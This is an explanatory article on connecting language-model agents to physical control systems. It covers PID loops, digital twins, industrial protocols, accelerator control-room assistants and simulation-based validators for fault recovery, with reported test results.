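# Language-model agents in physical control loops: digital twins, hardware interfaces and safeguards

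## Control loops, digital twins and language-model agents

A language-model agent in a physical control loop is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help run equipment. The program passes measurements to the model as text, the model proposes an action, and other software turns the proposal into a command for a valve, a motor or a heater. Researchers have connected such agents to factory lines, process plants, particle accelerators, laboratory instruments and rovers. Many of these set-ups include a digital twin, a computer model of the particular machine or plant, where the agent can try an action before using it on the real equipment.

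Engineers call this kind of equipment operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term for programmable systems that "detect or cause a direct change" in the physical environment, including building automation and transport systems. Most such equipment already runs under automatic control, so an agent is usually added to a system that worked without it.

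### One heater, one loop

An operator wants the water in an electrically heated tank to be at 60 °C. This target is the setpoint. A thermometer, which is the sensor, reads 55 °C. A controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get an error of 5 degrees, then calculates how much power the heater should deliver. The heater is the actuator, the device that changes the physical system, and the tank is the plant, control engineers' term for whatever is being controlled. A moment later the thermometer registers the effect and the calculation runs again. This repeating cycle is a control loop. It is a feedback loop because the result of each action comes back as the next measurement.

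The standard way to get from error to power is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the control signal (heater power), e is the error, and the three K's are gains, numbers an engineer chooses for the particular plant. In their standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) explain the terms as responses to the present error, past errors and the error expected shortly.

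The proportional term alone cannot hold the heater's water at its target temperature. If the room is at 20 °C and each percent of heater power holds the water one degree above the room, staying at 60 °C takes 40% power. With Kp set to 10% of power per degree of error, the power would fall to zero at 60 °C because the error would be zero, and the water would cool. The temperature settles instead at about 56.4 °C, where the remaining error of 3.6 degrees produces just enough power to hold it there. A larger gain shrinks this error but can make the loop unstable. In a worked example by Åström and Murray, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change unachieved, the response swings more with each increase, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

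The integral term closes the gap by adding up the error over time. As long as the water is below 60 °C, the sum keeps growing, and the power grows with it. The loop can settle only when the error is zero, because any constant nonzero error would keep changing the power. This holds for nearly any plant, provided a resting point exists.

The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. If the water is 5 degrees too cold but warming by 0.1 degrees a second, a controller that extrapolates 20 seconds ahead acts on an error of 3 degrees and reduces the heating early. Extrapolation also amplifies measurement noise, which is why many engineers leave this term out. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, cited by Åström and Murray, 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms. The derivative can help in temperature control, among other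 cases, because temperature measurements tend to have little noise.

If a person or machine sets a temperature that a heater cannot reach even at full power, the error persists and the integral term keeps growing without adding any heat. FBSwiki's *PID Control*, the textbook's companion page, calls this integral windup. The system must later overshoot to work off the accumulated error, unless the controller corrects for it.

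Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in the refining, chemicals and paper industries, in which 97% used PID feedback. An agent introduced into an industrial plant will therefore very likely encounter PID controllers, and much depends on whether it acts through them or bypasses them.

### The layers of industrial control

A refinery has thousands of control loops like the heater's, and each needs a setpoint. Industry handles this by arranging controllers in layers. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), divides them into field devices, regulatory control, advanced process control and production control. Plants divide the layers differently, and the table uses a common simplified version.

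| Layer | What it does | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what to produce and from which materials | Days to months |
| Supervisory systems | Show operators the state of the plant, change setpoints, coordinate loops | Minutes to hours |
| PLCs and other regulatory controllers | Run PID loops and on/off logic | Tens of milliseconds per PLC cycle; seconds to minutes for a loop to respond |
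| Field devices | Measure and move things: sensors, valves, motors, heaters | About a second or less |

A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs. It has to finish each cycle within a fixed time, since a correct output that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. Interlocks, rules that block an action while a dangerous condition holds, often run at this level too. Supervisory software sits above the PLC and mostly leaves fast control to it. A PLC might hold the flow of cooling water at a setpoint that an operator changes from a supervisory screen. At the top, corporate planners revise their allocations weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to the textbook section *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*.

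The layers differ mainly in speed. Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* calls separation by time scale the main principle for dividing control vertically, and claims that all complex systems use some such hierarchy. The separation works because a slow layer can treat the faster one beneath it as already settled. For example, a supervisor who requests 60 °C need not think about heater power, as long as she doesn't change the setpoint every two seconds.

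### What an agent is, and where it can sit

An agent's language model only produces text. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) describes the software around the model. One component combines the task and the current state of the equipment into a prompt, and another parses the model's answer into a form a machine can use, such as a structured data record or a command line.

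An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. A tool is a function the model can call to, for example, read the temperature, run a simulation or write a setpoint. Ordinary software checks each tool call and carries it out through whatever protocol the equipment uses. The result goes back into the prompt, and the model chooses its next step. An agent told to have a tank at 60 °C by eight o'clock as cheaply as possible might read the thermometer, simulate two heating schedules, write a setpoint of 45 °C, wait twenty minutes and read the thermometer again. The agent's loop wraps around the controller's much faster loop. During that twenty-minute wait, a PLC with a 50-millisecond cycle would run its PID calculation 24,000 times.

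That is only one arrangement. An agent can take any of four positions, and its mistakes look different in each.

The agent can set actuator values directly, such as the heater's power, without a PID controller in between. It must then respond as fast as the plant needs correcting. An agent that takes several seconds to answer may be fast enough for a large tank, but it can't control the speed of a motor this way.

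Agents can intervene more gently by changing a controller's setpoints. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, propose a system of agents that helps a process plant recover from faults. In one of their two test cases, the agents adapt the setpoints of a simulated chemical reactor that stays under PID control. The controller still handles noise and small disturbances, but it doesn't protect against a bad setpoint. If the setpoint is 95 °C instead of 60 °C, the controller will reach 95 °C just as accurately.

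Agents can also choose procedures by selecting and ordering steps that engineers have already built, such as "fill", "mix" and "drain". In Vyas and colleagues' other test case, a simulated mixing unit, the agents issue discrete commands like these. Each step may be sound by itself, so the errors to look for are steps in the wrong order and steps that do not fit the current state of the equipment.

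Finally, an agent can write control code. Vyas and colleagues mention an assistant from 2024 that generates fragments of automation code when operators ask. The model does not have to run while the machine moves, so its speed is not a problem. But a mistake in the code repeats on every cycle until somebody finds it.

### Model, shadow and twin

People use "digital twin" for anything from a three-dimensional drawing to a live simulation that controls a plant. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) classifies the literature by which way data flows automatically between the physical object and its digital counterpart.

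- In a **digital model**, neither way. An engineer types the tank's temperature into a simulation, reads off the answer and adjusts the heater by hand.
- In a **digital shadow**, from the physical system to the computer. The thermometer updates the simulation automatically, but nothing in the simulation reaches the heater by itself.
- In a **digital twin**, both ways. The simulation follows the tank, and its output changes the tank.

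When Kritzinger and Karner applied the test, they found plenty of work on models and shadows but little on twins in the strict sense. The distinction matters for agents. An agent can try any action in a shadow, and the worst outcome is a wrong forecast. A strict twin lets software change the plant, so an agent with access to the twin may be able to change the plant too.

Xia's thesis divides what a digital twin gives an agent into "representation" and "service". Representation is information about the equipment, including sensor readings and descriptions of its parts. Services are functions the agent can call, some of which move hardware. A system can be strong on one and weak on the other, and readers can't tell which from the label "digital twin" alone.

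Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a related technique that predates language models. Engineers connect the real controller to a simulated plant. For the heater, they would wire the actual PLC to a computer that produces the voltage a thermometer would give at 55 °C, reads the PLC's output, calculates how much the water would have warmed, and produces the next voltage. The PLC runs exactly as it would on site, but no real water is heated. Carmakers test anti-lock brake electronics this way, and jet engine makers test engine controllers this way, since a simulator costs far less than an engine and can simulate failures repeatedly.

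The method can catch faults that a purely simulated test cannot, such as errors in timing, wiring and signal conversion. To do this, the simulator has to keep strict time, with operating-system delays of about ten microseconds or less. The simulated plant may still be wrong, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a controller will work on the real plant.

### The 2023 origins

Two groups brought much of this together in 2023, soon after capable language models became available through programming interfaces. They started from opposite ends.

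In *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research Asia had GPT-4 choose actuator values for the heating and cooling of a simulated office building. At each step the model received the room temperatures in words, the outdoor conditions and some examples of earlier actions, and returned a valve opening for every room. The target was 22 °C, and the score rewarded comfort and low energy use. A run lasted 240 steps over ten simulated days, or one decision an hour. Building temperatures change slowly enough for a language model to set the valves directly.

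In the six main set-ups, which differed in the pool of examples available for the prompt, GPT-4 scored between 1.09 and 1.23. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) over 100 million simulated steps scored 1.21. An idealised predictive controller given the true outdoor temperatures ten steps ahead scored 1.35, and random actions scored −26.72. GPT-4 did best when shown only its own four most recent actions and their outcomes. Examples from expert controllers in other buildings could lower the score. With two of them alone, GPT-4 scored 0.51, compared with 1.01 with no examples. Feedback from the building being controlled was therefore more useful than expert examples from other buildings. The study's main comparison left out ordinary PID controllers and thermostats, the alternatives a building manager would want to see tested.

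In *Towards autonomous system*, Xia, Shenoy and colleagues (2023) had the model choose procedures for a real modular production system in a Stuttgart laboratory. A manager agent turned a request, such as repainting a returned nameplate, into a sequence of skills like "retrieve", "transport" and "print". Operator agents then broke each skill into functions of a single machine. The digital twin described the modules to the agents and supplied the addresses for calling their functions. The researchers left live operating data out of the twin to avoid having two versions that disagreed, and out of the prompts partly because the model had trouble interpreting changing numbers. The twin therefore lacked the automatic data flow from plant to computer that Kritzinger and Karner's test requires even of a digital shadow.

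Of 50 plans that the manager agent generated for one example task, 96% would run without error and 88% would make the right product, but only 6% would do so in the fewest possible steps. Xia and colleagues also pointed out that the model could give different answers to the same input, and that their agents were stateless: each call started afresh, and the model received no report of what its commands had done. Much of the later work tries to combine the tools and hardware of this system with feedback to the model, which Song and colleagues used without hardware.

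Joining control loops, digital twins and language-model agents raises the field's central difficulty, which is that the same command can be harmless in a simulation and irreversible on equipment. The operator agent in Stuttgart moved a transport robot by naming web addresses for functions such as "load" and "undock". Such a request need not show whether a real robot or a simulated one will respond, since that depends on what is connected at the other end. When GPT-4 chose a poor valve opening in the simulated office, the score fell, and Song and colleagues could run the ten days again. The skills in Xia and colleagues' example prompt include drilling, and a hole drilled in the wrong workpiece cannot be undone.

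## How an agent's output becomes a command to a machine

A language model's text reaches a motor through several pieces of ordinary software. Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) built such a chain in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models*, on the same Stuttgart production line as the 2023 system. One module of the line is a storage station with shelves, a robot arm and two conveyors. When a carrier for a workpiece arrives at conveyor C1, the chain works like this:

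1. A proximity sensor detects the carrier, and one bit in the control system changes from 0 to 1.
2. A program called the data observer turns the change into a sentence that engineers wrote in advance, saying that the sensor has detected a carrier at the start of conveyor C1. It adds the time and puts the sentence in an event log.
3. The agent's software builds a prompt from recent events and some standing text: the agent's role, the station's sensors and actuators, the functions it may call, and the procedure for normal operation.
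4. The model returns a short record in JSON, a text format with named fields. One field gives a reason and the other a command, `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`.
5. A program called the command handler parses the record. The record has to fit a schema, a description of the fields, functions and arguments that the software accepts.
6. The command handler looks up the service behind the function name and sends it a message in the protocol that the equipment uses.
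7. The controller runs the conveyor's motor forward for 13 seconds.
8. Sensors register the carrier's movement, and the data observer adds this to the log as a new event. In one logged run, this happened two seconds after the command.

The wording in step 2 needs care because a change in one bit can mean "motor on" for the device, the start of a transport for the station and the start of a logistics task for the production planner. Engineers therefore wrote rules for which changes each agent receives and how they are worded. If an event has no rule, the agent receives no message about it.

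The schema in step 5 rules out commands that name a nonexistent conveyor or a direction such as "sideways", but a well-formed command can still be a bad one. In one test case, conveyor C1 had failed to move forward, and the right response was to alert a supervisor. The model instead called a valid function with valid arguments, ordering the conveyor to run in reverse for two seconds to clear a possible jam.

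Software can check values as well as form. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters that connect agents to three industrial protocols. One of them, Modbus, treats a device as a set of numbered registers, many of which hold a whole number from 0 to 65,535. The adapter rejects anything larger. Without that check, software that keeps only the lowest 16 bits would turn a request for 70,000 into 4,464. The adapters also return every result in the same four fields (success, data, error and technical details), so an agent can tell a refused write from a lost connection. They completed all 480 normal test runs and returned a usable error in all 210 runs with deliberate faults. The tests used simulated equipment and no language model, so the results cover only the adapters.

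Designers can easily neglect step 8 because the command has already produced a reply. For the water heater, a reply to "set 60 °C" may confirm only that the controller received the request. Reading the setpoint back confirms that the controller has stored the value 60, but only the thermometer can confirm that the water is warmer.

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, tested a fault in a simulated factory where a conveyor segment reported success but the plate on it did not move. When one coordinating agent had a view of the whole factory, the system routed plates around the blocked segment in all ten runs, though nobody had programmed a response to the fault. Across all nine tasks, two other arrangements did best, with an average solve rate of 93%: a single agent controlling everything, and module agents that messaged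 each other directly. The simulation tracked where every plate was, an advantage the agents may not have in a real factory, where sensors would have to supply those positions.

### Three layers

Xia's thesis generalises the chain into three layers: the physical system with its controllers, the digital twin, and the language-model agents. Information travels up through the twin's representation of the equipment, and commands travel down through the twin's services. In the storage station, the data observer supplies data to the representation and the command handler calls the services, so the agent has no direct connection to a motor.

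The layers are divided in the same way. The storage station, for example, has its own twin and its own agent, so an engineer who changes the station knows which description and which prompt to revise. This twin passes data automatically in both directions, unlike the one in the 2023 system, so it is a digital twin in the strict sense. But a twin can pass along events and commands, and do everything else in the eight steps above, without simulating the conveyor or being able to predict what a command will do.

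Building the middle layer is much of the work. When Xia's group added interfaces to the existing line, the functions for reading data were usually straightforward, but those for controlling equipment required more caution. Some needed the manufacturer's own software to run. Xia acknowledges that the design suits modular plants better than older, tightly coupled ones, and that an agent depends on how complete and accurate the twin's descriptions are.

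### How often the command was right

To test the agents, Xia and colleagues assembled 100 cases, each with a prompt, some new events and a reference answer. They built the cases from events the twin recorded while a person operated the equipment by hand with a task in mind. In 68 cases the prompt contained a procedure for the situation. The other 32 involved something unexpected, such as a failed operation. A model's command counted as correct if it matched the reference answer.

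The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, and tested them again.

| Model | Routine cases | Unexpected cases | All cases | All cases after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen2-72B | 85% | 38% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 69% | 65% | 97% |
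| Mistral-7B | 37% | 63% | 45% | Unusable output |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 3% | 37% | 96% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 29% | 45% |

The much higher scores in the last column come from models that Xia and colleagues trained on the same 100 cases they used for the test. They acknowledge this and explain that, because the machine mostly repeats its tasks, they wanted to know whether a model could learn them. The scores of 95% to 100% show that several models could, but not how a fine-tuned model would respond to a new fault, because the "unexpected" cases were part of its training by the second test. The thesis lists the result as 95–100% accuracy in "adaptive event-driven control", which claims more than the test can support.

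Fine-tuning did not always help. Qwen2-72B got slightly worse after the researchers, short of computing capacity, used a training method that needed less computation. Mistral-7B stopped producing usable text. The thesis's summary table leaves out both models.

The scores before fine-tuning are a better measure of adaptability. GPT-4o handled every routine case, but Xia concedes that conventional PLC programs do simple, repetitive work more efficiently and reliably. The reason to add a language model is to handle events that nobody programmed for, and GPT-4o matched the reference command in 13 of 32 such cases. Some of its other answers may have been workable, since the test accepted only one command per case. Newer models may also do better than the 2024 models tested. Xia and colleagues concluded that anything below 100% was too unreliable for direct control and suggested that such agents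 propose actions for a person to approve.

### OPC UA, EPICS and the Model Context Protocol

The command handler in Stuttgart sends many of its messages over OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment from different manufacturers. An OPC UA server presents a machine as a tree of objects, variables and methods, each with a defined type. Another program can read or write a variable, such as a motor's speed, or call a method, such as "load".

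*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a language model connected to a Siemens PLC with four variables, including a motor speed at the address `ns=4;i=11` and a temperature at `ns=4;i=12`. A user typed a request, and the model's tool calls read or changed the variables through an OPC UA program.

EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, does a comparable job at particle accelerators and other large scientific facilities. It presents the facility as a long list of process variables, which are named values that programs can read and sometimes write. One might hold the current in a magnet and another the pressure in a vacuum pipe. The Advanced Photon Source, an accelerator near Chicago that produces X-rays, has a few million process variables. A program can easily get a value if it has the right name, so much of an agent's difficulty is in finding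 the name.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects the agent to its tools. According to *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025), an MCP server publishes a list of functions with descriptions and input formats. The agent's software can fetch this list while it is running and call a function with a structured message, so nobody has to train the model on the tool beforehand.

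In Köhle and colleagues' factory, each module has its own MCP server, which is the only component that stores the module's OPC UA address. The model receives only each tool's name, description and input format. To insert a wooden block, the agent sends an MCP call to the server, which calls the machine's "Insert" method over OPC UA. If an engineer replaces the machine, only its server needs updating. An accelerator would use EPICS instead of OPC UA.

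None of these standards determines whether a command is sensible. Xavier and colleagues point out that MCP also leaves the adapter to handle lost connections and blocked writes. Köhle and colleagues added a program that offers each agent only the tools that are currently valid. For example, the inspection tool appears only after a plate has been loaded, so the agent cannot select it too early.

### Single writes or whole procedures

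An engineer can give an agent a general tool that writes any value to any variable, or a tool that runs a complete, tested procedure. The general tool leaves more for the model to get right.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source and recommend giving agents tools that carry out whole procedures. With only low-level tools, an agent that wants an image must move motors, operate a shutter and collect data from the detector in the right order. A single `acquire_image` tool can take a location and scan settings and run those steps in fixed code. Engineers can test that code once, whereas an agent with low-level tools must work out the sequence each time. Du and colleagues add that long lists of low-level tools take up space in the prompt and make a model's behaviour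 less predictable.

One of the facility's agents measures emittance, roughly how spread out a particle beam is. It selects a configuration, starts an existing routine that varies the magnet settings, and returns the fitted result with plots. The agent does not write any of the scanning logic, so it cannot put the steps in the wrong order, though it could still choose the wrong configuration.

The drawback is that someone must build the procedure in advance. Fault-finding and set-up often require combinations that nobody anticipated, so Du and colleagues would keep low-level access as an exception for such work. Agents can also help create the procedures. At the same facility, an agent searched two years of archived data for beam position monitors that had repeatedly stopped responding. An expert checked its method, and the staff then packaged it so that anyone could repeat the survey on request.

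### How Osprey selects tools and makes a plan

At the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, an accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, some tasks come up too rarely for anyone to build a procedure for them. The control-room agent, the Accelerator Assistant, can write scripts for these tasks. It runs on the Osprey software framework (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025).

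Osprey first has a model condense the conversation into a clear task description. For each available capability, such as searching the archive or running a script, it then prompts a model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether the capability is relevant to the task. Each prompt includes examples for that capability. Only capabilities that get a "yes" go into the planning prompt, so that prompt doesn't have to grow whenever the facility adds a tool. A wrong "no" would hide a tool that the task needs, but Osprey can repeat the selection if a step fails.

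Next, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, stating which earlier result each step will use. The Stuttgart agent instead chooses one command after each new event. An operator can inspect a complete plan, and a missing step can be found before anything moves. But the plan can go out of date, so Osprey allows a limited number of retries and can make a new plan after an error. Hellert and colleagues argue that agents which decide step by step are more likely to lose track of long tasks. They illustrate their approach with two case studies but do not compare the two methods on the same tasks.

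### The Advanced Light Source experiment

Osprey's main demonstration on real equipment used insertion devices, arrays of magnets that make the accelerator's electrons emit X-rays. Staff tune the X-rays by changing the gap between the magnets, but this can also disturb the electron beam. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the beam's vertical size at a given gap differed when the gap was opening and when it was closing, a dependence on history called hysteresis.

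A mistake could be expensive. Any interruption of the beam at this facility typically costs at least 30 minutes and affects dozens of experiments.

In one short paragraph, the user asked the assistant to find the smallest and largest gap of every device over the previous three days, then write a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back. The script should use 30 points, wait five seconds at each for the device to settle, and measure the beam size five times at a rate of five per second. The user also asked for a plot of beam size against gap.

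The assistant then had to turn "ID gap" and "beam size" into exact EPICS names. The control system has more than 230,000 process variables. The assistant's search tool, PV Finder, keeps the search manageable by covering only about 10,000 important ones. Its database comes from a description of the accelerator that the laboratory's MATLAB software already used. PV Finder splits a request into separate items and picks out the system and keywords for each. An agent then explores the database through a small set of permitted queries.

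The request determined the rest of the plan, which was to convert "the last three days" into dates, fetch the archived gap values, calculate each device's range, run the scan and draw the plots. Because the ranges came from the archive, the scan stayed within gaps that the devices had recently used.

The assistant wrote separate Python scripts for the calculation, the scan and the plots, using three calls to a model for each. The first call produced an outline of the script, the second a description of the results it should return, and the third the shortest code that would work. Hellert and colleagues found that asking for the code in a single call could produce fragile or overcomplicated scripts. The scan would change settings on the accelerator, so an operator had to approve it.

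The scan ran on the real machine and produced a plot for each device. As the researchers had expected, none of the devices showed significant hysteresis. The result therefore demonstrates that the assistant could carry out a measurement correctly, but it revealed nothing new about the accelerator.

Hellert and colleagues report that the assistant cut preparation time about a hundredfold. They say that finding the variables and writing and debugging the scripts would typically take an expert several hours and took the assistant a few minutes. The expert's time is an estimate for one task, and no expert was timed doing it. Cutting five hours to three minutes would be a hundredfold saving, while cutting two hours to five minutes would be 24-fold.

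The measurement still took about an hour. Waiting and measuring alone take six minutes per device with 30 points in each direction. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would fall from six hours to just over one, which would still help staff who have to write such scripts under time pressure.

### Errors on the way to the machine

Even when an agent makes a sensible decision, errors can occur between the model and the equipment. Du and colleagues describe several such errors and their remedies, based on experience at the Advanced Photon Source.

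A command can go to the wrong device if two tools have similar names. Models often receive their tools as one flat list, in which `acquire_image` might belong to any of several instruments. Du and colleagues suggest including the instrument in the tool's name, as in `aps2idd.acquire_image`. If the software still can't identify the target, it should return an error so the agent does not guess.

Units cause a similar problem. The temperature variable in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* is a 16-bit whole number. That type doesn't specify a unit, so 600 could mean 600 °C or, on a controller that counts in tenths of a degree, 60 °C. Developers can avoid this by stating the unit in the parameter's name, such as `temperature_celsius`, doing any conversion in ordinary code and rejecting implausible values.

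Another hazard is that a model can request several tool calls at once, and the software may run them at the same time. This is fine for two archive searches, but two scans could send the same motor to different positions. The software should mark an instrument as busy and refuse further commands until the current operation finishes. Some beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source do this with the Bluesky Queue Server, which runs measurement procedures one at a time. An agent can read a value during a scan, but the server refuses a write because the scan occupies the single slot that the write needs. The server can block only commands that pass through it, so preventing a person or another program from moving the motor directly requires a lock closer to the instrument.

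A task such as a scan may take an hour, but many model interfaces require a result for every tool call before the conversation can continue. If the agent's software waits for the scan to finish, the user cannot ask about it or tell the agent to stop it. If the software times out, the agent may treat the scan as failed while the motors are still moving.

Du and colleagues solve this by returning an interim reply after a set time, with a job number and the status "executing". The scan continues in the background, and the software later delivers the result under the same number. Engineers can also provide one tool to start a task and another to check on it, though the agent must then decide when to check. After a request to cancel, the task should be treated as still running until the equipment confirms that it has stopped.

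The last error is sending a command twice. This can happen when the controller accepts a command but the connection fails before the reply arrives, because the agent cannot distinguish this from a command that never reached the controller. Software can safely repeat a failed request to the language model, since no equipment has moved, but only some machine commands are safe to repeat. Setting a heater to 60 °C twice does no harm, but running the storage station's conveyor forward for 13 seconds twice could carry the workpiece past the robot arm.

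To avoid carrying out an operation twice, the software should give each operation a permanent number and check with the service that carries out commands what happened to it before sending it again. The service must keep a record of each operation even if the agent's program crashes. Du and colleagues warn that numbering alone cannot guarantee that the equipment acts only once. If the record is unclear, the agent should read the sensors to find the workpiece before it sends another command.

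## Testing a proposed action in the digital twin before carrying it out

A schema and a range check can stop a malformed command, but they would accept a well-formed order to run a jammed conveyor in reverse. Engineers can find out what an action would do by first trying it in a simulation that starts from the plant's present state. Some digital twins include such a simulation, and researchers have built it into a loop in which a language model proposes an action, the twin simulates it, and the result is checked against fixed rules. If the proposal fails, the model tries again.

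Most of this work concerns fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a plant running safely when something goes wrong, such as a pump weakening or a pipe clogging. Conventional methods deal well with faults that engineers anticipated when they designed the plant. For other faults, operators rely on alarms, diagrams and experience, and researchers hope language models can help with these.

### The loop as an algorithm

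Take a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat. A cooling jacket carries the heat away, but deposits have built up on its surface, a fault called fouling, and the temperature is rising. In the system that Vyas and colleagues describe in *From Detection to Action*, the loop would run like this:

1. A monitoring program compares sensor readings with their normal ranges and identifies the fault. It uses statistics or conventional machine learning, with no language model.
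2. A database query collects what engineers have recorded about the affected equipment: how the parts connect, which operating states can follow one another, and what limits apply.
3. A language model chooses the state that the plant should move to.
4. A second call to a language model turns this choice into commands or setpoints, such as a lower inflow.
5. Ordinary software copies the plant's current state and its fault into the simulation, applies the action and calculates what follows.
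6. A rule-based validator checks the simulated result. It looks for broken interlocks and limits, slow recovery, overshoot, and actuators moving faster than they can.
7. If the result passes, the action goes to the plant. If it fails, the model receives the reason and proposes again. The reason is a prewritten sentence where engineers foresaw the failure, and otherwise a language model can word it.
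8. If the attempts or the time run out, a fallback controller or safety system takes over.

Vyas and colleagues call all the components "agents", but only steps 3 and 4 always use a language model.

In a companion paper, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the loop as three equations. Without the time subscripts, they are:

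p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

a ~ π(· | p), with a in A

z = V(x, a, K, M)

The first equation builds the prompt p from the plant's state x, the fault f, the relevant part R of the stored plant knowledge K, and the history h of earlier rejections. In the second, the language model π draws an action a from the set A of permitted kinds of action. The tilde means the draw is random. In the third, the validator V returns a verdict z using the plant knowledge and a model of the plant, M. The software applies the action only if the verdict is "accept". Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to h and returns to the first equation.

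The arrangement confines the language model's randomness to the middle equation, but it protects the plant only if step 8 works as described. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety system at this point in the design, but in its pseudocode the program carries out the current action anyway once it reaches the reprompt limit. The plant was simulated, so nobody was at risk. On real equipment, a validator with this rule could delay a bad action but not block it.

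The same experiment compared ways of describing a plant to the model in step 2. The task was to run a simulated mixing unit with a clogged pipe, which required more pump power. With a description in plain English, GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right and needed one reprompt. With drawings of the pipework and operating states, it got 14 right and needed five reprompts. With the simulation's source code, it got 12 right, needed six reprompts and processed five times as much text as with the plain English description.

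### What a validator can detect

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues distinguishes symbolic validators from simulation-based ones. A symbolic validator compares the proposed action with stored facts about the plant. It can check whether valve V201 exists and whether the plant may go straight from "fill" to "drain". This takes almost no computation and always gives the same answer for the same input, but it ignores how the plant behaves over time, so it would approve a reactor temperature that the cooling system could never reach.

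A simulation-based validator would reject that temperature because the simulated reactor would stay too hot even with its cooling valve fully open. This validator takes longer to run, so the model gets fewer attempts and needs more information from each rejection. Vyas and colleagues recommend feedback that names the limit, the size of the violation and the actuator involved. They would also stop the loop when the same kind of failure keeps recurring, rather than only after a set number of attempts.

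Many recoveries need both kinds of check, because a fault may force the plant into a different operating mode, which then needs new setpoints. The software must track which check failed, or the model may reject a good mode because of a bad setpoint.

A slow action still needs monitoring after the validator approves it. During a gradual temperature change, for example, the software can keep comparing the measured temperature with the twin's prediction and raise an alarm when they diverge. This gives some protection against an inaccurate twin.

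### Two simulated plants, ten runs per fault

Vyas and colleagues used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, in their main experiments. Both are well behind current models. They tested each fault ten times with each model.

The first plant was a simulation of a mixing unit in a Hamburg laboratory. Three tanks fill in turn and then empty through a pump into a fourth, and a second pump provides a bypass. The agents choose the next operating state from a set of eight and decide which pumps and valves to switch on. Four of the five faults require the bypass, while the fifth, a faulty sensor, leaves the main route usable. A run succeeded if the unit reached a stable final state with no safety violations and within the limit on reprompts.

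The second plant was a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which three PID controllers held the temperature, the liquid level and the inflow. The agents could change only the setpoints of these controllers. A run succeeded if the validator accepted one of the model's recovery proposals within five reprompts and the software applied it. Runs that ended with the fallback controller counted as failures even if the reactor kept operating, so the failures in the table are not necessarily accidents.

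| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Failed pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing unit | Clogged pipe | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor | Weakened outlet pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |

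Vyas and colleagues report totals for the mixing unit of 60 out of 60 with GPT-4.1-mini and 51 out of 60 with GPT-4o-mini. These totals seem to include ten runs without a fault, because the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. On the fault runs alone, GPT-4.1-mini scored 50 out of 50 with no reprompts, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41 out of 50. The reactor totals are 28 and 23 out of 30, respectively.

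GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the mixing unit needed. With the main pump weakened, however, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary because it kept starting that pump along with the bypass. The planning step had already chosen a state that avoided the damaged pump, but the action step reassessed the fault and overrode the plan. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action step to the actuators on the chosen route, which would prevent this mistake.

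With the faulty sensor, the error came earlier, in the planning step, which often chose the bypass when nothing was wrong with the main route. The action step then carried out the wrong plan without error.

Reprompting fixed only some of these errors. Among GPT-4o-mini's runs that needed correction, it fixed 44% with the weakened pump, 33% with the faulty sensor, and all of them with the other three mixing faults. It fixed none with the reactor's cooling valve stuck, and most of those six failed runs used up their attempts on setpoints that did not pass the simulation. GPT-4.1-mini always found an acceptable answer for the same fault, after about two reprompts on average. Feedback can correct a slip, but a model that has misunderstood the fault may keep proposing variations of the same bad idea, which the validator can only reject until the fallback takes over.

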